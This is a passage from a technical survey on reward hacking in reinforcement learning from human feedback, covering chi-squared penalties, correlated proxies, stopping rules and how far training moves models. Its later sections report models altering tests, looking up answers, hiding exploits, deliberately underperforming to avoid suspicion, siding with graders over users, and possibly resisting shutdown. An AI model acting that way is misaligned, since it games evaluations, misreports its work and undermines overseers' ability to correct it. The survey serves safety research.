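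Suppose a policy always gives the same answer. If the starting policy gives that answer half the time, C is 2. If the starting policy gives it once in a thousand times, C is 1,000. A penalty on χ² therefore penalizes how unreliable the reward model may have become, while KL divergence is not as directly connected to the reward model's error.

Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO treats β ln(P(x)/Q(x)) as the policy's implied reward, χPO uses

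β [P(x)/Q(x) + ln(P(x)/Q(x))].

The added ratio comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because it prevents any probability from reaching zero, which DPO's rearrangement requires. If rewards range from 0 to R, the penalty keeps any response from becoming more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the starting policy, up to a constant. Under a KL penalty, the limit is e^(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 with the chi-squared penalty and about 22,000 with KL alone.

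Under the guarantee, with n comparisons and a suitable β, the true reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of any other policy P* by at most a constant times √(C*/n), where C* is the coverage coefficient of P*. χPO's policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, including the starting policy. The known guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training could have chosen.

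Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four answers. The first has a true reward of 0.5, and the starting policy gives it half the time. The second has a true reward of 1 and the third has 0, but the starting policy gives each with probability only 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. The fourth also has a true reward of 0 and has the remaining probability. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14 percent chance that neither the second nor the third answer appears in the data. A reward model could then wrongly score the third answer highest.

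If it does, then at β = 0.03 the KL-regularized policy gives the worthless third answer almost every time, and its true value is close to zero. The χPO policy gives that answer less than 1 percent of the time and has a true value of 0.496, close to the 0.5 that the first answer would earn. A larger β raises the KL-regularized policy's true value to about 0.47 at best. In this case, the main advantage of chi-squared is that a badly chosen β does much less harm.

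Their experiment gave a similar result. They trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
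| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting for DPO, one pass with β = 0.05, DPO and χPO performed too similarly to tell apart. With a penalty ten times weaker, DPO collapsed but χPO did not. However, χPO also stayed much closer to the starting policy in KL divergence at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from moving less. χPO also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

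The guarantee assumes that training can reach the ideal policy and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this kind for preferences in general, which may be circular.

### Measuring distance by the states a policy visits

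For an agent that acts over many steps, the usual penalty compares the new policy's choice of action in each state with the starting policy's and averages the difference over steps. Small differences can add up. Suppose the starting policy moves a dial one notch up or down with equal probability, and the new policy moves it up 51 percent of the time. The divergence is only 0.0002 nats per step, but after a million steps the new policy has turned the dial up by an average of 20,000 notches, which is 20 standard deviations from the starting policy's average.

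Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure how far apart the policies are in the states they visit and the actions they take there. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the starting policy's states and actions. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing such a proxy yields a lower true reward than the starting policy's.

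In their traffic example, a few automated cars try to improve the flow among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short travel times when people drive normally. A policy optimized for average speed makes the automated cars block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move freely while the others wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on an on-ramp for long, so limiting how far the visited states can differ from those in normal driving would discourage this.

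Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the starting policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of 1. The average of this error can rise by at most √χ². If the proxy rises by g, the true reward must therefore rise by at least

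(g − √(1 − r²) √χ²) / r.

If a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, and a policy raises the proxy by 1.2 standard deviations at a χ² divergence of 2 from its starting policy, then the true reward has risen by at least 0.44 standard deviations. Beyond a χ² divergence of 4, the same proxy gain would not guarantee any increase in the true reward.

A developer can check the condition without knowing the true reward of the new policy, but the condition is hard to meet when the proxy is weak. No policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ², and at a correlation of 0.3 the condition requires an increase of at least 95 percent of that maximum. The theorem also doesn't apply to policies that visit states the starting policy never reaches.

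Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. The lower bound becomes

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²),

which gives 0.51 instead of 0.44 in the example. Rearranging the two formulas shows that they are positive in exactly the same cases. Liu and colleagues' bound therefore gives a better estimate of a guaranteed improvement without extending the guarantee to more policies. In five test environments, their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

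Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, in a small game about watering tomatoes, and on a chatbot. For the chatbot, they used a larger reward model as the true reward. They trained another network to estimate how much more likely each state was under the new policy than under the starting policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

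| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

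Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than it started. The insulin simulation best shows the problem with comparing actions. Its proxy overweights the cost of insulin, and a policy that gave slightly less each time took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. In this simulation, a KL penalty on visited states and actions already reached −48.9, so nearly all the improvement came from changing what the penalty compares. In the tomato game, the same KL penalty reached only 6.86, so most of the gain came from the chi-squared divergence.

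For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states, and the advantage of chi-squared was within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools. Their comparison also makes all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because they chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer normally cannot observe.

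Even the bound for visited states can miss a rare disaster, because a developer has to estimate r from samples. Suppose the true reward ordinarily has a variance of 1, but one outcome in 10¹² has a reward of minus a billion. That outcome adds a million to the variance and cuts a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.0008. A sample of a million outcomes would almost certainly not include it, so the developer would still estimate the correlation at 0.8.

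## Can optimization be stopped before the true reward falls?

A limit on the distance from the starting policy protects the true reward only if it stops optimization before that reward starts to fall. The proxy score doesn't show where that point is, because it keeps rising afterward. Developers can use the amount of training data as a guide for adjusting the limit, but not to locate that point in a particular run. To stop in time, they need other information, such as a bound on the proxy's error or a way to detect that results are getting worse.

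### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from such a bound. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action a in each state s, with later steps counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t),

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. With finitely many states and actions, the possible values of η form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners are policies that never choose at random.

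A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction earn more. Karwowski and colleagues assume that training roughly follows the steepest route up the proxy. Inside the polytope, this route runs straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the route reaches a face of the polytope, it can't continue straight, so it follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

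For example, suppose a robot splits its visits equally between a kitchen, where it can wipe the counter or do nothing, and a study, where it can clear the desk or do nothing. Let x and y be the shares of visits to each room on which it acts, so the possible policies form a square. The proxy counts clear surfaces and equals x + 0.2y. The true reward is x − 0.3y, because the robot mislays papers when it clears the desk. The directions in which the proxy and the true reward increase fastest are 28 degrees apart.

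From (0.5, 0.5), the steepest route up the proxy first leads to (1, 0.6), and the true reward rises from 0.35 to 0.82. The robot now wipes the counter on every visit, so it can raise the proxy further only by clearing the desk more often. Doing so until the proxy reaches its maximum at (1, 1) lowers the true reward to 0.70. The proxy rewards clearing the desk more often even though this lowers the true reward, but on the way to (1, 0.6) the gains from wiping the counter more often outweigh that loss.

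### A stopping rule from an angle

Suppose a step moves the policy a distance d through the polytope, at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises by |R| × d × cos φ, where |R| is the length of the proxy's reward vector (counting only the part along which policies can differ). If the true reward's direction is at most θ away from the proxy's, it is at most φ + θ away from the step. The step can't lower the true reward as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, which means that cos φ is at least sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

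(rise in proxy) / (distance moved) < |R| sin θ.

A developer can run this test without seeing the true reward. Along the steepest route, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance never increases, so once a step fails the test, all later steps fail too.

In the robot example, |R| is 1.02, so a bound of 30 degrees gives a threshold of 0.51. The proxy rises by 1.02 per unit of distance on the way to (1, 0.6) and by only 0.2 after that, so the robot stops at (1, 0.6), where the true reward peaks. But it would also stop there if the true reward were x + 0.3y, which is within 30 degrees of the proxy too, even though continuing would raise the true reward from 1.18 to 1.30.

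The stopping rule guarantees that no step up to the stopping point lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues also state that the stopping point has the best worst case of any policy on the route, but this isn't always true, because a later step may lower only the candidate rewards that earlier steps raised most. With three rooms, a proxy of x + 0.5y + 0.2z and a bound of 12 degrees, the rule stops before the last stretch, but continuing would raise the worst-case gain from 0.717 to 0.729.

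The test has the same form as Laidlaw and colleagues' condition for guaranteed improvement, but it uses cos θ instead of the correlation and ordinary distance instead of chi-squared divergence. It is just as hard to pass when the proxy is weak.

### How often did the true reward fall, and what did stopping cost?

The experiments used four kinds of small simulated worlds: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff the agent can slip off, worlds with random transitions between up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. They computed the policies with value iteration instead of training networks, and increased optimization pressure by making the policies less random.

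The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 cases. The falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and smaller when the agent was short-sighted. The number of states made no significant difference. These proxies were random mixtures, so 19.3 percent isn't an estimate of how often human-designed proxies will fail.

The stopping rule kept the true reward from falling in every case, but it gave up an average of between 10 and 44 percent of that reward, depending on the type of world. This was partly because the true reward would not have fallen in about four in five cases even without the rule. Losses varied widely. Karwowski and colleagues report a median loss of only about 0.1 percent in the random worlds and more than 40 percent in the cliff worlds.

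The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of θ. An overestimate only makes the rule stop sooner, but if the true reward lies outside the bound, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. To estimate θ, developers would need a trustworthy evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgement. If they can keep improving that estimate, stopping needn't be final. Karwowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops, gets a better proxy and continues will eventually reach the best policy if the proxies become arbitrarily accurate.

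### A planner that limits its own search

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) applies a similar test to simulated robots that search for plans while they act. The starting policy imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, the planner takes the next 20 actions that this policy would choose and makes 256 noisy copies of that plan. A reward model trained on preference comparisons scores each copy. The planner averages the copies, giving more weight to those with higher scores, carries out the first action of the average, and starts again. Lowering the temperature, λ, makes the weights favour high scores more strongly. At very low temperatures, the planner picks the top-scoring plan, as best-of-n does.

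Bakshi and Bose used the exact simulator to predict the results of the planner's plans, so any harm that a perfect scorer would have avoided had to come from the learned scorer. In a drawer-opening task, with a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, lowering the temperature from 3 to 0.01 cut the true return from 707 to 504, and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With a scorer trained on 300 comparisons from a person, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time.

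The person's choices matched the true ranking in 97.6 percent of the pairs where they expressed a preference, and no other scorer in the study did better on held-out comparisons. The problem seems to have come from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart. The planner has to choose among similar plans, and the labels gave little information about which of those is better.

On a window-opening task, harder search improved the true return regardless of how many labels the scorer had. Within each task, the change in true return roughly followed ad − bd², the formula that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. For two simulated walking robots, the true return peaked at a KL divergence of about 1 to 1.4 nats. With 500 labels, the true return fell from the start on the drawer task and a plate-sliding task, so it was best not to search at all.

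To decide how hard to search, let wᵢ be the factor by which the planner changes the weight of plan i, so that every wᵢ is 1 if all plans count equally. The distance moved, s, is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)², which is also the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If the scorer's errors have standard deviation σ across the plans, then

true gain ≥ estimated gain − σs.

The weights with the highest guaranteed gain have the form wᵢ = max(0, (scoreᵢ − c)/λ), where c makes the average weight 1. For these weights, λs is the extra estimated gain from moving one more unit of distance, and it shrinks as the planner searches harder. The planner should therefore lower the temperature until λs, which it can compute from its own weights, falls to σ. As in the polytope, it stops when the proxy rises too little per unit of distance.

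The estimated gain per unit of distance can never exceed the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the planner should weight all the plans equally instead of searching.

Suppose four plans score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.91. Some search is worthwhile because the scores have a larger standard deviation, 1.12. The rule gives a temperature of about 1 and puts 0, 8, 33 and 58 percent of the weight on the four plans. The estimated gain is then 1.0, and the true gain is at least 0.17. Picking the top plan would raise the estimated gain to 1.5, but the true value could fall by 0.08.

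### Finding out how wrong the scorer is

The planner has no access to σ. Disagreement among five scorers underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share many mistakes. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was no better a guide. One drawer scorer ranked 88 percent of them correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns.

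Bakshi and Bose therefore have a judge rank 100 pairs of the planner's proposals. If the scorer agrees with the judge on a share c of the pairs, they estimate the correlation as ρ = sin(π(c − ½)) and set σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. Agreement on 75 percent of pairs gives a correlation of 0.71. If agreement is 50 percent or lower, the planner doesn't search.

The table shows average true returns. Except in the last row, every search uses a learned scorer.

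| Method | Runner | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Hard search, perfect scorer | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

The calibrated rule avoided the collapses, and with human labels it correctly ruled out search. But in every column except the hopper's, the robot would have done better by following the cloned policy without planning. On the window task, where search helps, the rule allowed too little of it.

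Most of these calibrations used a perfect judge, which a real robot wouldn't have. A judge who shares the scorer's mistakes can't reveal them. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With rankings from a second person, it succeeded in all 10. The guarantee also covers only the choice among plans at a single step, not the whole sequence of states the robot then visits.

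Improving the labels helped more than choosing a better stopping point. When the researchers used half of the 500 drawer comparisons on the planner's own trajectories, the return from hard search rose from 504 to 834. Scoring each plan by the average of five scorers trained this way, minus their disagreement, raised the return to 975, above the cloned policy's.

### Two routes to the same proxy score

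Both stopping rules limit how far optimization goes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try instead to steer optimization towards policies for which the proxy is accurate. Suppose two very similar answers get very different proxy scores. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, the proxy must be wrong about the difference. A policy on a narrow peak of the proxy produces many such pairs, so training should favour broad peaks.

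Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the gradient, which tends to be large near narrow peaks. To apply the penalty, they compute the gradient, move the parameters a tiny distance along it, and compute the gradient again. The change in the gradient, divided by the distance moved, shows how to adjust the parameters to make the gradient smaller.

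In one test, a small language model graded a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems. Before training, 37.5 percent of the answers were correct. Training without a penalty reduced this to 1.9 percent, while a KL penalty raised it to 55.5 percent and gradient regularization raised it to 67.8 percent. In a run with a smaller model and no penalty, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the grader by adding extra brackets and tags.

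Developers can measure the size of the gradient without knowing the true reward, so it could serve as a warning, though it would miss some failures. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour a region where the proxy is flat but wrong, in which case a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, but words are discrete.

The same paper tests reference resets, which other researchers had introduced to keep the KL penalty from outweighing the reward. Training starts with an ordinary penalty for distance from the starting policy. After a fixed number of steps, usually 200, the current policy becomes the new reference, and the penalty starts again from zero. If every stage reached its best policy, the first would end at P₁ ∝ Q e^(r/β), the second at P₂ ∝ P₁ e^(r/β) ∝ Q e^(2r/β), and the k-th at

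P_k ∝ Q e^(kr/β).

This is also the best policy for a single stage with the weaker penalty β/k, so in theory resets should achieve nothing that a weaker penalty couldn't.

In practice, resets did better than any fixed penalty the researchers tried. They trained a billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the gold reward. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a single stage at β = 0.06, which has the same ideal policy as five stages with resets. After 1,200 steps, about when the two runs should match, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Weakening the penalty in steps while keeping the original reference also helped, but not as much as resets.

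If both runs had reached the ideal policy, their true rewards would have been identical, so the difference must come from the policies they reached instead. Many policies can have similar proxy scores at similar distances from the start. Gao and colleagues' KL penalty had acted like early stopping, but resets seem to change which policies training reaches. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because the gradient shrinks late in each stage, as the policy settles on a broader peak, and the new reference then keeps the policy near that peak.

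The explanation is plausible, since the reward model's error on the policy's own answers fell along with the gradient. But the direct comparison covers only one task and one small model, and a network supplied the gold reward. In a wider test with four models, resets clearly raised the win rate for three, from 62 to 78 percent in the best case, and made no real difference for the fourth. A KL budget can still limit how far a policy moves, but two policies that use the same budget may differ in quality.

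### Stopping when things visibly get worse

Neth considers a simpler strategy, "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and optimize it until things start getting worse. They then stop, look for a better proxy, and repeat. They need to know whether true value is going up or down, but they don't have to measure everything they value. The strategy may never reach the best outcome, and it may not improve on the starting point, because true value can fall from the first step.

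Early stopping works best when the true reward declines gradually and people can undo the decline. During training, developers can save copies of the policy, test each with a judge they trust, and go back to the best one. The judge is a proxy too, but choosing among 20 saved copies puts far less pressure on it than training against it would. If the true reward falls as slowly after its peak as in Gao and colleagues' formulas, developers who notice the decline late lose little true reward.

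But Neth points out that people may not notice the decline. True value may depend on things that nobody measures, or the effects may arrive late. A moderate delay can cancel the benefit. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, suppose people see the effects only after happiness has risen by another 0.5. By the time they see the first sign of decline, true value has already fallen to about 5.7, below its starting level of 6.

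People also have to work out why things are getting worse. A natural disaster or a hostile actor may lower true value while the optimization is still helping, and stopping would then be a mistake. Good luck elsewhere could also hide the harm the optimization is doing. Even when people know a proxy is failing, they may have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimizing it.

Some harm is also irreversible. Going back to an earlier copy of a trading agent does not recover the money it lost. If the relation between proxy and true value changes suddenly, as in the regime change Manheim and Garrabrant describe, the first visible sign of decline may be the disaster itself. To prevent such harm, developers need a bound in advance, but these bounds depend on an angle or an error that developers have to estimate from ordinary cases.

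Finally, the strategy assumes that the system will let people stop it. Gradient descent cannot prevent developers from ending a training run, but an agent acting in the world might. An agent that maximizes a proxy usually expects a lower score if people switch it off, which gives it a reason to resist or to hide the decline in true reward. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth still considers this problem easier to solve than constructing the best proxy for every situation.

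## How far from its starting policy does present-day training take a model?

Some recent training recipes have no limit on how far the model moves from its starting policy, so they lack the protection such a limit can give the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues point to two open models from 2025, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, whose developers dropped the KL penalty for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

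Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and measures how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the group's average. Training makes the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight responses pass a check, each pass counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but it can also run without one.

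Developers drop the penalty because it slows training, limits how much the policy can learn, and may not improve the result. The original reason for the penalty is also weaker when a program scores responses by comparing the final answer with the known one. A reward model is reliable mainly on responses like those the annotators compared, whereas such a program works equally well on strange responses, provided it checks what the developers want. Ackermann and colleagues warn that leaving out the penalty risks reward hacking when the proxy is a reward model or a language model acting as judge.

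A recipe can also include a penalty that hardly limits the model. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using GRPO and a KL penalty with β = 0.02. Because GRPO measures scores in standard deviations, scoring one standard deviation higher offsets roughly 50 nats of KL divergence at this β. Their proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 new questions, accuracy fell from 50 percent, which is chance, to 7 percent, and the share of properly formatted answers fell from 90 percent to 11 percent. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, which probably cut off the final answer. The proxy was deliberately crude, so the experiment doesn't show how often real training goes wrong.

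### How far does training go without a penalty?

No developer of a leading model appears to have published how far its reinforcement learning moves the policy in KL divergence. The best evidence comes from much smaller models, and it is fairly reassuring. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They compared reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from elsewhere. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning had moved the model less and done less damage to its other abilities.

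Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to the source of the training examples. On the chemistry questions, they tested two methods that train on the model's own responses and two that train on outside ones. The methods that used the model's own responses kept it closer to its starting policy, whether or not they also made wrong answers less likely. Training on a model's own responses can only reweight answers it already gives with some frequency, while outside examples may include answers it would almost never give.

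They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among those that always pass. This is the starting policy restricted to its passing responses, so it is 0.92 nats away if the starting pass rate is 40 percent and 13.8 nats if the rate is one in a million.

But the closest policy that always passes the tests may still cheat. Suppose a starting policy solves a programming task once in a thousand tries, and once in a hundred tries writes code that passes the tests without solving the task. The closest policy that always passes keeps this ratio, so it cheats 91 percent of the time. It is 4.5 nats from the starting policy, while a policy that always solves the task is at least 6.9 nats away. Staying close helps here only if the starting policy produces proper solutions more often than exploits,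 and on hard tasks it may not.

Ordinary gradient steps can make the imbalance worse, because they most strongly reinforce passing responses that are already common. In the simplified policies that Shang and colleagues analysed, the exploit would at first be reinforced ten times as strongly as the proper solution, and it would make up more than 99 percent of passes by the time nearly every response passes. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post about work at the research group Geodesic, discusses such "rich-get-richer" dynamics as a reason to study a model's state before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

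Small changes to a network's weights are not good evidence of a short distance. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds, across eight models and seven algorithms, that a single dominant direction of weight change accounts for over 99 percent of the gains in reasoning. That describes the shape of the change and not how much the model's outputs shift. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in how much a network forgot, while the size of the weight changes explained between 34 and 58 percent. (They measured the divergence from the starting policy to the new one. The opposite direction, which the theorem uses, explained 93 percent.)

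The starting point also changes from one stage of training to the next. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares twenty released pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning. Nearly all the starting models already reasoned at length, and several had learned to do so by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. A model may therefore end close to where its last training stage began but far from the human text used to train the earlier models it derives from. Staying close to a starting policy is reassuring only if that particular policy is benign.

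### Recent models that exploit their tests

Capable models exploit the programs that grade them. A 2025 summary by the US standards agency NIST collects several cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw models alter tests or scoring code and look up the answers used to check their work. Users of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, found agents reading a project's later history, which might contain information about the fix. The evaluation company Scale AI found models searching the internet for benchmark answers. When it blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

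Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that models can pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model could not have known this. Some solutions counted this way may therefore result from misunderstandings, but they distort a score just as much.

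Newer models still do this. In 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Gao and colleagues had warned that their fitted curves might not hold for models capable of such strategies.

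These cases show that exploitation remains in finished systems, but not how far training had to move the models from their starting policies to produce it. The distance could be short, because an agent that can open any file will sometimes open the one containing the tests even before any reinforcement learning, and training only has to make that behavior more common.

### One training run, early and late

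Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made a more systematic comparison. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the released model. The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is broader than Turner's notion because it includes models that please the grader in order to get something else.

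A model that serves its grader and one that serves its users act alike as long as the two want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore created conflicts. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and the users prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the grader's preferred style, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style when the users prefer it, the measure is

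ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Other versions of the test replace the users with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

Both preferences had to be swapped at once because, when an earlier version's documents described only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership would want whatever the law required. Once the documents described conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

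On average across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their preferences changed relatively little in comparisons that left out the grader.

The largest reported difference concerns honesty, in a case where the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, told grader rewards completion | Broke promise, told grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
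|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The documents had side effects, so the gap between the percentages means more than the percentages themselves. Both versions pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below its level without any documents, probably because they drew attention to honesty. On the tests for reward-seeking, both checkpoints mentioned their graders in the written reasoning of 30 to 32 percent of transcripts. Training therefore changed how often the model thought about graders less than it changed how much its beliefs about them affected what it did.

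In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues order the o3 checkpoints by stage of training, not by distance from the starting policy, but their result could occur at a small distance. Raising the probability of one answer to a yes-or-no question from 40 to 87 percent takes a KL divergence of only 0.48 nats, so a limit of a few nats per response would not have prevented the result.

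The result may also be specific to that run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect and did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was one person's project during a course, and OpenAI probably trains its models with far more reinforcement learning. But Olmo's developers had dropped the KL penalty, so training without one doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

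### Why might varied training favour reward-seeking?

If reward-seeking does grow during training, one explanation is that it accompanies success on many different tasks. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training spreads traits that the reward doesn't target. They arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

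change in the average trait = Cov(w, z).

Here z measures the trait in each response, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability. The equation is the same covariance rule that determined whether true value rises under a KL penalty, but with any trait in place of true value. In language models trained with GRPO, estimates from the equation closely tracked the measured changes.

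For example, suppose 30 percent of a model's responses have a confident tone. Suppose also that confident responses pass a check 60 percent of the time, and the others pass 40 percent of the time. Training the model to imitate only its passing responses raises the confident share to 39 percent. After ten such rounds on new tasks with the same pass rates, the share is 96 percent, although nobody rewarded confidence.

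Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make traits more common. The researchers verified it experimentally across different models and training pipelines. Like the o3 study, the framework concerns how often a behaviour occurs as training proceeds, and it doesn't determine how far, in nats, training moves a model from its starting policy.

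*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see why variety could matter, suppose a model can pass each task either with a trick specific to that kind of task or by working out what the grader rewards, and each successful update makes the strategy used 1 percent more likely. If both strategies succeed equally often, 1,000 updates on one kind of task leave their relative likelihood unchanged. If the updates are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick is strengthened by at most 10 updates, while all 1,000 can strengthen the general strategy. The general strategy then becomes about 19,000 times more likely relative to each trick, enough to overtake it even after starting out 10,000 times rarer.

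A more careful toy model in *Physics of RL* shows a similar pattern. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to become dominant. The boundary between the cases where it does and doesn't become dominant is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The calculation assumes that an update on one task strengthens the general strategy equally on all others. Real transfer is weaker, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to depend on context. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. Trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, and training on a variety of tasks strengthens it in the same way. Reward-seeking gains on it only when a faulty grader rewards something other than what the user intended, so its advantage depends on how many training tasks have such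 graders.

### What a tight limit costs

Developers could respond by restoring a strict distance limit, but this would also restrict what their models can learn. To raise the success rate on a task from p to s, a policy must move at least

s ln(s/p) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

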